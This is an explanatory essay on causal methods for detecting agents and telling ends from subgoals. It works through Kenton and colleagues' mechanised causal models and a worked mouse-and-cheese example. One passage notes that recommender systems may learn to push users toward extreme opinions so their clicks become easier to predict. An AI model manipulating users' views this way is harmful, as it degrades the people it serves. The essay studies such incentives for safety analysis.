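# Detecting agents and measuring goal-directedness by intervening on the environment

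## What can be learned about a system's goals by changing its environment?

An agent, in the sense used here, is a system that acts to bring about particular outcomes, and this property is called goal-directedness. Researchers in AI safety study it because a program that competently pursues a goal can do harm in situations its designers did not foresee. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that change what a system's actions lead to, and looks for agents among the systems that change their behaviour in response. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar causal model to measure goal-directedness by how much better an observer predicts a system's behaviour when assuming that it pursues a given goal than when assuming that it acts at random. Both proposals also face the problem of distinguishing goals that a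 system pursues for their own sake from goals that it pursues only as a step towards something else.

### What behaviour alone leaves open

Someone who walks to the bakery every morning may want bread, exercise, or a chat with the baker. We won't learn which by watching more mornings of the same kind, but we might by seeing whether they still set out when they know the bakery has run out of bread.

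A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an observer supposes a system to maximise. For any behaviour, the observer can write down a utility function that gives 1 to that behaviour and 0 to every other, so that the system counts as a perfect maximiser. A function that gives every outcome the same number also works, since no other behaviour could score higher. Saying that a system maximises some utility function therefore does not rule out any behaviour.

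Kenton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If the goal is to reduce the flow of water, the rock is optimal. An engineer could cut a stone plug to the same shape, and measuring the water would not distinguish the two. But if the pipe had been wider, the engineer would have cut a wider plug, whereas the rock would have been the same size.

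They contrast the rock with a firm that sets the price of its product to maximise profit. The firm chose its price because of what it expected that price to bring about, so if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably set a different one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues make the same point in *Agency from a Causal Perspective* with a man who waters his lawn because water makes the grass green. If the grass did not need water, he would probably leave the sprinkler off. Kenton and colleagues therefore centre their definition on whether the system would act differently if its actions had other consequences, as the firm would but the rock would not.

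Orseau and colleagues earlier proposed that a system is an agent if naming an objective makes the description of its behaviour much shorter. Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. The definition considers only what the system actually does, so a rock that is optimal by accident may count as an agent. And if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already so short to describe that no objective could shorten it. Asking whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences avoids both problems, because even a system that follows a very simple rule may change that rule when the consequences change.

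However, a firm that never hears about its customers' new habits will keep its old price and look just like the rock. So when a system fails to adapt, the experimenter has to rule out ignorance of the change before concluding that the system has no goal.

### The intentional stance

Both proposals start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance uses what the thing is designed to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett holds that any system whose behavior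 can be predicted reliably and extensively this way really has beliefs and desires, and that whether the strategy succeeds is an objective matter.

Dennett saw that this might count too many things as agents. One could describe the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and the lectern would stay put as predicted. He replies that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The same is true of the rock in the pipe.

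MacDermott and colleagues quantify the predictive part of this idea. Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, and Kenton's forum summary of *Discovering Agents* (2022) describes the definition as building on Dennett. The definition adds the change in consequences. Dennett's essay makes a similar point when he imagines a thermostat with ever richer senses and more things it can do. He remarks that such a device, if placed in a changed environment, would move into a new state that suits the new conditions.

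### A mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues use a small example to introduce the concepts needed to state the question precisely. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. X is the position where it lands. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The mouse does not see the cheese before it chooses, although it may have learned the odds.

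A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It may land on the right and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or it may slip to the left and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. That makes 0.70 in all, against 0.30 for a mouse that chooses left. In general, choosing right beats choosing left by

(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

which comes to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 here. The product is positive when p and q lie on the same side of one half and negative when they lie on opposite sides. A mouse that wants the cheese should therefore go right in the first case and left in the second, and if either number is exactly one half the choice makes no difference.

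A **causal graph** consists of variables and arrows from causes to effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that a variable's values can represent whether an event occurs, a range of incompatible events, or a quantity. The mouse's graph is D → X → U. It has no arrow from D to U because the mouse's choice affects the cheese only through the mouse's position. X is a mediator, a variable through which a decision affects a later outcome.

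A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable in the graph. The equation gives the variable's value as a fixed function of its causes and of background variables, which are the only source of randomness. With right coded as 1 and left as 0, X equals D if the mouse keeps its footing and 1 − D if it slips. U equals X if the cheese is on the right and 1 − X if it is on the left.

**Interventions.** An intervention is an outside change that replaces one of these equations and leaves the others alone. A hard intervention fixes a variable at one value. For example, an experimenter could intervene on X by moving the mouse to the right-hand square, whatever it chose, which makes the chance of cheese 0.9. A soft intervention replaces the variable's rule with a different one, under which the variable may still depend on its causes. An experimenter could re-lay the ice so that the mouse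 usually slides the wrong way, which lowers p from 0.75 to 0.25, or put the cheese mostly on the left, which lowers q from 0.9 to 0.1.

Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Suppose the mouse picks a side by tossing a fair coin. An observer who sees it on the right should put the probability that it chose right at 0.75. An experimenter who put it there by hand learns nothing about its choice, so the probability stays at 0.5. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues note in *Causality: A Brief Introduction* that a table of how often each combination of values occurs is not enough to predict the effect of an intervention, because it does not show which variables influence which.

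*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal model. Models at the first level support predictions from correlations, and those at the second support predictions about interventions. Models at the third level also support counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Suppose the mouse chose right, slipped to the left and found no cheese. The cheese must have been on the right, so the mouse would have eaten if it had not slipped. A structural causal model gives this answer by holding the background variables fixed while changing the slip. Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents needs only second-level data, which are records of what happens under interventions.

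### Before or after the policy

The timing of an intervention also matters, because an agent's response to a change is evidence about its goals only if the agent could have learned about the change before settling on its policy. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it does. The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy is just a probability of going right. Kenton and colleagues imagine the mouse playing the same game many times and adapting based on earlier rounds. If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left in every round, the mouse can learn this and change its policy. If the experimenter makes this change for only one round, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse goes right as usual and probably misses the cheese. That mistake is not evidence that the mouse doesn't want cheese, since it had no chance to adapt.

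### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram labels each variable in a causal graph as one of three types: decisions, which an agent controls; utilities, which the agent tries to maximize; and chance variables, which are everything else. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) draw the mouse's decision D as a square, its position X as a circle and its utility U as a diamond.

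The agent supplies a policy for the decision, which has no equation of its own. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility, the average of U weighted by probability. For the mouse on the ice, the best policy is to go right, with an expected utility of 0.70. Once the policy is set, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model again. An arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it chooses. The diagram for the mouse on the ice has no such arrow. MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse that does not slip and sees which side the cheese is on, so their diagram has an arrow from the cheese's location to the decision.

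Influence diagrams can show what a system has an incentive to do, but the results depend on which variables are labelled as decisions and which as utilities. Kenton and colleagues argue that modellers often assume the causal model without much justification, and that mistakes in it can carry over into a safety analysis. They aim to get the labels from experiments, although the labels still depend on which variables the modeller chose to include.

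### Ends and subgoals

An end, which many authors call a terminal goal, is an outcome that an agent pursues for its own sake. A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is an outcome that an agent pursues because it leads to something else the agent wants. In the example, the cheese is the mouse's end. Landing on the right is a subgoal, worth something to the mouse only because the cheese is usually there. Dennett illustrates the difference with the game of asking "Why?" People want many things as the best means to other things, and the questions normally stop at a basic desire, such as food or comfort, for which nobody expects a further reason. In the literature on influence diagrams, *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, describes a related concept, the instrumental control incentive, which concerns an agent's influence on its utility through some other variable. The mouse has such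 an incentive over its position.

Three mice could all go right under the original settings, p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, for different reasons. The first wants the cheese. The second wants to be in the right-hand square and does not care about cheese. The third goes right from fixed habit, regardless of the outcome. If each mouse learns the new odds before it settles on a policy, and the first two choose as well as they can, the mice choose as follows.

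| Setting | Wants the cheese | Wants the right-hand square | Goes right from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | right | right | right |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | left | left | right |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | left | right | right |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.1 | right | left | right |

Changing only the ice distinguishes the third mouse, which behaves like the rock in the pipe, from the other two. It doesn't tell those two apart, because both now do best to choose left and let the ice carry them to the right. Moving the cheese does, because the first mouse follows it and the second stays with its square. But this change alone would not distinguish the second mouse from the third, which acts from habit. An experimenter needs both changes to tell all three apart, and must also have thought of the right-hand square as a possible goal.

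A mouse that wants cheese only to fill its stomach would make the same choices as the first mouse in all four rows of the table, so the table does not distinguish them. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to add stomach fullness to the model and offer cheese that does not fill the stomach.

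## How can experiments on a causal model reveal an agent?

The mouse's causal graph, D → X → U, does not show which variable is a decision and which is a utility. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for finding out. An experimenter adds to the graph the rule that sets each variable, changes these rules one at a time, and records which other rules change in response. If a variable's rule changes because of what that variable leads to, the variable is an agent's decision.

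### Mechanism variables

The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese (its utility) are object-level variables, which describe what happens in one round of the game. Kenton and colleagues pair each with a mechanism variable, which fixes how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the position, X̃, is the probability p that the mouse keeps its footing. The mechanism of the utility, Ũ, is the probability q that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism of the choice, D̃, is the mouse's policy. A **mechanised structural causal model** is a structural causal model with exactly one mechanism variable for every object-level variable.

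This model keeps the arrows of the original graph and adds an arrow from each mechanism to the variable it governs. Arrows may also run from one mechanism to another, and these are the ones that reveal agents. An arrow from X̃ to D̃ means that the mouse's policy depends on how the ice behaves. Unlike the object-level arrows, the arrows between mechanisms can form a loop, as when two competing firms each set their pricing policy in response to the other's.

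Many methods in causal modelling assume that mechanisms do not affect one another. In the usual example, some countries have more high ground than others, but the physical law relating air temperature to altitude is the same in all of them. An agent breaks this assumption because it chooses its policy based on other mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the assumption for data that agents help to produce, such as sociological data.

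A slip probability cannot act on a policy directly, but a causal graph can still have an arrow from one to the other. Kenton and colleagues explain where such arrows come from with the example of a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and collects the payout. In round one, the machines' odds affect the payout, which the program records and uses to adjust its policy for round two. If a modeller leaves the choice and payout of round one out of the graph, an arrow remains from the odds in round one to the policy in round two. Merging the two rounds gives a single arrow from the odds to the policy, which stands for everything the program learned in earlier rounds. To intervene on the odds in the merged graph, an experimenter has to change them in every round. Measuring the policy requires watching many rounds after the learning has settled down, and strictly speaking infinitely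 many.

This way of drawing mechanisms comes from Hammond and colleagues, who use it for games with several players. In one of their examples, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy chooses whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring system decides whether to hire the worker based only on whether they went. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard-working worker and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard-working one away.

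Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, and the firm learns this before it chooses a hiring policy. The firm can no longer infer anything about a worker from a degree, so its best policy is to hire everyone, which earns it 0.5 on average, compared with a loss of 0.5 if it hired nobody. The worker's expected payoff is 5 minus half the average cost of university, or 4.25. The worker's policy is therefore one of the mechanisms the firm responds to, as long as the firm knows of the change.

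In these games the modeller has already labelled the decisions and utilities. Kenton and colleagues remove the labels and try to recover them by experiment.

### Finding the arrows

Leave-one-out causal discovery is a method for finding arrows. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter fixes every variable except the possible effect, then changes only the possible cause. If the probabilities of the effect change, there is an arrow. The mouse's model has six variables, so the experimenter has thirty ordered pairs to test.

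Among the object-level variables, the mouse's choice (D) changes where it is likely to land (X), so there is an arrow from D to X. To test for an arrow from D to U, the experimenter also has to fix the position, for instance by placing the mouse on the right. The chance of cheese is then 0.9 whichever way the mouse chose, so there is no arrow from D to U.

The same method applies to the mechanisms. With the original settings, p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, going right yields cheese with probability 0.70 and going left with probability 0.30. Setting q to 0.1 reverses this. A mouse that goes right now finds cheese with probability

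0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30,

and a mouse that goes left finds it with probability 0.70. A mouse that has learned the new odds will switch from right to left, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. If the experimenter restores q to 0.9 and sets p to 0.25, the chances come out the same, and the mouse again switches to the left. This gives an arrow from X̃ to D̃. There are no arrows in the opposite direction, because training the mouse always to go left changes neither the ice nor the odds of finding cheese on each side.

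Some changes to the ice would not have produced a response. If p falls only to 0.6, going right still yields cheese with probability 0.58, so the mouse has no reason to switch. If q is one half, no change to the ice matters. The method therefore requires trying every combination of settings, and one combination that produces a response is enough to establish an arrow. In practice, a response is strong evidence of an arrow, but seeing no response to a few changes only weakly suggests that the arrow is absent.

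The method is certain to find the right graph if it has the results for every possible intervention, since an arrow is by definition a dependence of this kind. But each added variable multiplies the number of combinations. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods of causal discovery exist, though these usually need further assumptions.

### Which arrows to expect

Theory can also predict which mechanisms an agent will respond to. The prediction goes back to Koller and Milch's *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001). To make large games easier to solve, they asked which other decision rules a player needs to know to choose the best rule for a particular decision.

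In their example, a tree in Bob's garden blocks his neighbour Alice's view of the ocean, and Alice considers poisoning it. Bob cannot see whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he may pay for a tree doctor. Alice needs to know Bob's rule, because the poison is less likely to kill the tree if Bob would call the doctor. Bob does not need to know Alice's rule, because once he has seen how sick the tree is, its chance of dying does not depend on whether she poisoned it. Koller and Milch say that Bob's decision is strategically relevant to Alice's, which means that a change in his rule alone can make her best rule no longer optimal.

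They also found a way to determine strategic relevance from the graph, called s-reachability. They add an imaginary new cause to the variable in question and check whether it could still make a difference to any of the player's utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything the player observes when making it. If it could not, the variable's rule is irrelevant in every game with that graph. If it could, the rule is relevant in at least one such game, although particular numbers may cancel the effect in others.

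Koller and Milch applied this criterion to decisions. Kenton and colleagues extend it to variables of every type, following *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021). They prove that, under the assumptions of their correctness theorem, leave-one-out discovery finds an arrow into a decision's mechanism exactly where the criterion predicts one. For the mouse on the ice, a new cause of X could change the mouse's position and, through it, the utility, so the criterion predicts that the policy will respond to the slip probability, and it does.

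The criterion gives a different answer for a mouse that sees the cheese before it moves. Once the mouse has seen where the cheese is, a new cause of the cheese's location could make no further difference. "Go to the cheese" is the best policy whatever the odds, so the mouse will keep to it when the odds change. An experimenter who changed only those odds would find no sign of an agent. To get a response, the experimenter would have to change what going to the cheese achieves, for example by feeding the mouse only when it goes to the empty side.

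### From the arrows to a game graph

The arrows into D̃ show that the mouse's policy depends on both the ice and the cheese, but not which of the two the mouse values for its own sake. To find out, the experimenter repeats the tests with some causal links cut and marks some of the arrows between mechanisms as **terminal edges**. A terminal edge runs from the mechanism of something the agent values for its own sake to the mechanism of a decision. For the mouse, the arrow from Ũ to D̃ is terminal and the arrow from X̃ to D̃ is not.

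A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them, whichever way the edges point. The experimenter then removes the mechanisms and keeps the object-level arrows. Kenton and colleagues call the result a game graph, which is an influence diagram that may contain several agents. In the mouse example, the graph has one agent, whose decision is D and whose utility is U, and X is a chance variable.

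Removing the mechanisms can also remove important information. Recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, may learn to push users towards extreme opinions because that makes their clicks easier to predict. To avoid this, Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed scoring the system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The influence diagram has no path from the user's changed opinions to the score, which suggests that the system has no incentive to change them.

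Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the designers obtained the model of the user. If the designers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how recommendations sway people would change the model and therefore what the system recommends. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions. If the designers obtained the model in some other way, this need not happen, yet the influence diagram would look the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust an analysis of incentives that uses just the influence diagram only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of variables that are not decisions. A drawback of the method is therefore that a modeller has to study the mechanisms before relying on the simpler diagram.

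### When the procedure is sure to work

Kenton and colleagues prove that if five assumptions hold, the procedure recovers the true game graph, including its arrows, labels and division into agents.

The core of the proof is a method for revealing any decision. The experimenter picks a decision and a utility downstream of it, then sets the mechanisms between them so that each variable copies the one before. The utility is then 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0, so the agent will choose 1. If the experimenter reverses the last rule, so that the utility is 1 only if the agent chooses 0, the agent will switch. For the mouse, this means removing the ice and moving the cheese from always on the right to always on the left.

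The recipe works only if the experimenter can give every variable any rule, which is one of the five assumptions. This is realistic in a computer simulation, where rules can be changed by editing code, and Kenton and colleagues see simulations as a promising place to automate the method. It is much less realistic elsewhere, since an economist studying a firm, for example, cannot make customers buy more whenever the price goes up.

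Agents must also choose the best available policy after every intervention, so they must know about the intervention and work out how to respond. Few real systems meet this standard. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with limited computing power might accept any policy close enough to the best one. Suppose a mouse accepts any policy whose chance of cheese is within 0.5 of the best. When the experimenter sets q to 0.1, going right gives the mouse a 0.30 chance of cheese instead of the possible 0.70, so it may not switch. If there were no ice and the cheese moved from always right to always left, the mouse would have to switch, because going right would give it no chance of cheese. Stronger interventions can therefore make up for some imperfection in the agent, if the experimenter can carry them out.

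The policy must be the best in every situation the agent could face, including situations that never arise. Without this requirement, a mouse that sees the cheese, and knows that it is always on the right, could have any rule for cheese on the left. If the odds changed so that the cheese was sometimes on the left, the mouse would have to replace a bad rule, and the experimenter would find an arrow that the s-reachability criterion does not predict. Hammond and colleagues find the same difference in the hiring example. Workers know whether they are lazy, so a worker who chooses well in every situation can ignore the share of lazy workers in the population, though that share can matter to a worker who only has to do well on average.

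Another assumption is that an agent always chooses the same way between equally good policies. Suppose the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position, so that left and right are equally good, and then moves the cheese. If the mouse's choice happened to change at the same time, the experimenter would conclude that the mouse had not been responding to the effects of its choice, and would fail to label D as a decision. Programs that learn may well violate this assumption, since two training runs with different random starting points can end in different but equally good policies.

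This approach assumes that only decisions can have rules that adapt to what lies downstream, which is a weak version of the common assumption that mechanisms do not affect one another. The assumption fits the ice and the weather well, but less clearly fits things that people build for a purpose, such as a thermostat whose designers matched its rule to the heater.

The remaining assumption is that each agent has at least one decision that leads to one of its own utilities. Paths of this kind must link all of an agent's decisions and utilities together, and must not link them to those of another agent. Without such links, nobody could tell one agent from two. If a woman's chess moves were unrelated to her choice of lunch, no experiment on those choices could show that the same person made both.

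Kenton and colleagues regard this last assumption as the most restrictive and the other four as more benign. That may be right for a theory of ideal agents, but for anyone running the experiments, the need for optimal behaviour and complete control over the mechanisms looks like the larger obstacle.

If the assumptions fail, the procedure can still detect a decision, although it may also report decisions that are not there. Detection requires the model to include the agent's utility or a mediator on the path to it, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to change which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond. These conditions are much easier to meet than the full assumptions, so the method is better suited to showing that some agent is present than to identifying every agent and its goals.

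### Systems with known answers

Kenton and colleagues check the procedure against systems whose structure they already know, working out on paper what the experiments would find.

The simplest example is a chain of three variables with no agent, in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. No mechanism responds to any other, so there are no terminal edges, and the result is an ordinary causal graph. The rock in the pipe also gives an ordinary causal graph, because its size does not respond to the width of the pipe.

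**Actor and critic.** Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to obtain a high reward. Some systems of this type have two parts. An actor chooses an action, and a critic estimates how much reward each possible action would bring. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as wanting only to choose the action that the critic rates highest, so its utility is the critic's estimate for the action it takes. The critic wants this estimate to be accurate, so its utility is

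−(reward − estimate)².

Suppose the critic correctly estimates action a at 3 and action b at 5, so the actor chooses b. The experimenter changes the world so that b brings a reward of only 1. A critic that can adapt lowers its estimate for b, and the actor switches to a. But leave-one-out discovery tests the actor with the critic's rule held fixed, so the estimate for b stays at 5 and the actor keeps choosing b. There is therefore an arrow from the mechanism of the state to the critic's rule but none to the actor's, because the state affects the actor's policy only through the critic.

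The terminal edges form two separate groups, one joining the actor to the critic's estimate and the other joining the critic to its accuracy, so the procedure finds two agents. This settles a puzzle that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had raised about influence diagrams. The actor and critic together steer the world towards high reward, but a modeller might reasonably draw the critic as the only agent and treat the actor as a chance variable. In that diagram neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the system appears to have no incentive to influence them. The experiments would show that this diagram is wrong because the actor is also an agent.

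However, the standard analysis of incentives covers only one agent, so it can't explain what the two agents are trying to do together. Kenton and colleagues give two solutions. One would be to develop a version of the analysis for several agents. The other is to leave the critic out and model the system more coarsely, which produces a single agent that does have an incentive to influence the state and the reward. The number of agents the procedure finds therefore depends on how much detail the modeller includes.

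The procedure can also assign several decisions to one agent. In one example, a program acts twice, and each time a human may replace its action before it takes effect. When the program chooses an action, it cannot see whether the human overrides it, but it may have learned how often and in what way the human does so. Its policy responds to the rule for overriding, because ignoring that rule would generally lower its utility. Terminal edges connect both decisions to the same utility, so the procedure correctly treats them as decisions of one agent.

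**A human and a robot with the same utility.** The same logic fails if two agents want the same thing. In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a human without knowing exactly what the human wants. The human knows, and the robot can learn about these preferences only by watching what the human does. Each acts twice. Because they share the same utility, terminal edges connect all four decisions to it, and the procedure identifies only one agent. This case violates the assumption that an agent's decisions and utilities have no links to another agent's.

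Kenton and colleagues believe that the arrows between mechanisms are correct in this case and that the mistake comes from grouping decisions by shared utility. They suggest that using what each decision-maker knows might fix it. A single agent making all four decisions would have to know the preferences when making the human's moves and forget them when making the robot's. The mistake matters for a safety analysis because a diagram that merges the human and the robot cannot represent the robot misunderstanding the human.

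In the other failure, the procedure misses an agent altogether because the agent's utility is not downstream of its decision. This can happen when one agent's choice affects only a second agent's utility, and the second agent's choice affects the first agent's utility. Suppose a city will build a footpath on one side of a river, and a café owner must choose a side before seeing where the path goes. The owner wants to be next to the path. The city does not care where the path is, but it wants the café on the north side. If the owner knows that the city always builds on the north side, the owner will open there, as the city wants.

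The procedure identifies the owner as an agent but labels the city's choice and utility as chance variables. To test whether the city responds to a change in what it wants, the experimenter has to hold the owner's policy fixed. But the city influences the café's location only through the owner's expectations. With the owner's policy fixed, the location does not depend on the path, so the city has no reason to prefer either side.

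A modeller could still see the influence in the graph of mechanisms, where arrows lead from the city's policy to the owner's policy, then to the café's location and the city's utility. But the theorem's assumptions exclude agents that plan to use such a route, and Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to do so. This gap could be serious in practice, since promises and threats also work by changing what other people expect.

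## How does the causal test tell an end from a subgoal?

The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, so Kenton and colleagues cut causal links to find out whether it values its position or only the cheese. If the mouse cares where it lands only because of the cheese, it should stop caring once its position no longer affects whether it eats.

### The two conditions for a terminal edge

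An experimenter cuts a link by changing the rule for the variable that the arrow points to. A **structural mechanism intervention** gives a variable a rule under which its probabilities are the same whatever values its object-level causes take. To cut the link from the mouse's position (X) to its utility (U), the experimenter could give the mouse cheese with 90% probability wherever it lands. The mouse must be able to learn about this rule before it settles on a policy, so the experimenter applies the rule in every round.

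After the change, the variable no longer depends on any of its object-level causes, including those the experimenter was not studying. If a cat sometimes took the cheese, the handouts would remove the cat's influence too.

Now consider an arrow from the mechanism of an outcome W to the mechanism of a variable V, which may turn out to be a decision. The arrow is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

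1. V's rule still responds to changes in W's mechanism when every variable that W directly affects ignores W.
2. V's rule does not respond to changes in W's mechanism when every variable that V directly affects ignores V.

The first condition checks that W matters to the agent apart from anything W leads to. The second checks that V's rule adapts because of what V leads to.

As in the search for arrows, a single combination of settings that produces a response is enough to meet the first condition or break the second. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with no terminal edges. It adds one when it finds a response with W's effects cut, and removes it if it finds a response with V's effects cut.

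### The mouse that wants only cheese

The first arrow to test runs from the ice to the policy. The experimenter gives the mouse cheese with probability 0.9 wherever it lands. Lowering p, the probability that the mouse keeps its footing, from 0.75 to 0.25 then changes where the mouse ends up but not its chance of eating, so it has no reason to change its policy. The same holds for any other fixed chance of cheese, so the arrow fails the first condition and the mouse's position is a subgoal.

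The arrow from the cheese to the policy is different because U does not affect any other variable in the model, which leaves nothing to cut. The mouse still goes right when q, the probability that the cheese is on the right, is 0.9, and left when q is 0.1.

To check the second condition, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, for instance by carrying it to the right-hand square in three rounds out of four and to the left-hand square in the other. The chance of cheese is then 0.70 when q is 0.9 and 0.30 when q is 0.1, whichever way the mouse chose. The mouse does worse when q is 0.1, but no choice would help, so it keeps its policy. The arrow meets both conditions, so the cheese is an end.

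Kenton and colleagues describe terminal edges in their shorter summary by the first condition alone, but the test also needs the second, because a rule can respond to a change for reasons unrelated to the rule's own effects. Suppose the experimenter alters the ice by cooling the floor, and the cold makes the mouse veer to the left. The mouse would veer even if its position had no effect on the cheese, so the first condition alone would make its position look like an end. But the mouse would also veer if its choice had no effect on its position, so the arrow fails the second condition and the experimenter discards it.

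This safeguard can also exclude a genuine end. Suppose a mouse likes the right-hand square for its own sake and also veers left in the cold. The arrow from the ice then breaks the second condition, even though part of the mouse's response comes from liking the square. To isolate that part, an experimenter would need to change the ice without chilling the mouse.

The same test works on the system with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which tries to estimate their rewards accurately. The critic's rule responds to changes in how actions affect the state of the world. Suppose the experimenter fixes the reward at 4 whatever the state. An accurate critic then estimates 4 for every action, however the actions affect the state. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the arrow from the mechanism of the state to the critic's rule is not terminal. The critic responds to the state only because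 the state affects the reward, which determines whether the critic's estimate is accurate.

### A mouse that also likes its square

A real agent may want something both for its own sake and for what it leads to. In an invented example that is not from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse gains 1 from getting the cheese, as before, and also 0.2 whenever it lands on the right-hand square.

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, going right is worth 0.70 for the cheese plus 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for the square, or 0.85 in all. Going left is worth 0.30 plus 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, or 0.35. In general, going right beats going left by

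(2p − 1)(2q − 1 + 0.2).

The experimenter cuts the link from position to cheese. The cheese now adds the same amount to both moves, so only the square can affect the mouse's choice. Going right is worth 0.15 and going left 0.05. If the experimenter lowers p to 0.25, going right is worth 0.05 and going left 0.15, so the mouse switches to going left and lets the ice carry it to the right.

The table gives the advantage of going right over going left for both mice, with q = 0.9 where the link is intact.

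| Setting | Wants only the cheese | Also gains 0.2 on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Link intact, p = 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Link intact, p = 0.25 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Link to cheese cut, p = 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Link to cheese cut, p = 0.25 | 0 | −0.10 |

The arrow from the ice to the policy now meets the first condition. To check the second, the experimenter compares two rules that set the mouse's position regardless of its choice. For example, one rule carries the mouse to the right in three rounds out of four, and the other does so in one round out of four. The mouse cannot affect where it ends up under either rule, so its policy stays the same. The arrow is therefore terminal, and position counts as an end. The cheese also counts as an end, because the mouse still goes left when q falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the ice is as it was.

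Without the cut, this mouse is hard to tell from one that wants only cheese. Both make the same choices in all four combinations of p = 0.75 or 0.25 and q = 0.9 or 0.1. They differ only when q is between 0.4 and 0.5, where the cheese is slightly more likely to be on the left but this mouse's liking for the square outweighs the difference. With a gain of 0.01 instead of 0.2, this range shrinks to between 0.495 and 0.5, and an experimenter could easily miss it. Once the link is cut, any liking for the square, however small, determines what an ideal mouse does.

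Cutting the link to the cheese can weaken the test for a less than ideal mouse. Suppose the mouse accepts any policy within 0.5 of the best. Without ice, the mouse still has to follow the cheese when the experimenter moves it from always right to always left, because the wrong choice is at least 0.8 worse than the best. With the link cut, the wrong choice is never more than 0.2 worse, so the mouse never has to respond, even though it likes the square.

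The labels also don't show relative value. The test gives the square, worth 0.2, the same label as the cheese, worth 1, because it records only whether the policy changes.

### Why only utilities should pass

Kenton and colleagues' method for proving that the procedure finds every decision also shows that it finds every utility. In that setup, reversing the utility's rule makes the agent change its decision even if the utility's effects on other variables are cut, so a terminal edge runs from the utility's mechanism to the decision's mechanism.

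The proof that only utilities pass the test is by contradiction. Suppose a variable W is not a utility, but a terminal edge runs from W's mechanism to V's mechanism.

Under the theorem's assumptions, V must be an agent's decision, and the agent will change its policy only if the change in W's mechanism affects the utility it can expect.

The experimenter holds every mechanism fixed except those of W and V, so the change can affect the agent's utility only through W. But W is not one of the agent's utilities, and the variables it directly affected no longer depend on it. The change therefore cannot affect any utility, so the agent has no reason to respond, which contradicts the existence of the terminal edge.

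For the mouse that wants only cheese, W is its position. The ice can affect how much cheese the mouse gets only by changing where the mouse lands, and the cut stops that position from affecting the amount of cheese.

This argument depends on the model containing everything the agent values. If W leads to an outcome that the agent wants but the modeller left out, the experimenter cannot cut the link between them. A change in W's mechanism can then still affect that outcome, and the agent may respond.

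### When the model leaves out what the agent wants

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a utility is missing from the model but its direct causes are present, the procedure labels those causes as utilities.

They illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint, from which someone builds a thermometer that may or may not give correct readings. If the model includes all three variables, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision, the correct reading a utility, and the thermometer a chance variable, because the designer cares about the thermometer only for its readings. If the modeller leaves out the readings, the designer still draws a different blueprint on learning that the builders interpret blueprints differently. The thermometer now affects nothing else in the model, so the procedure labels it a utility.

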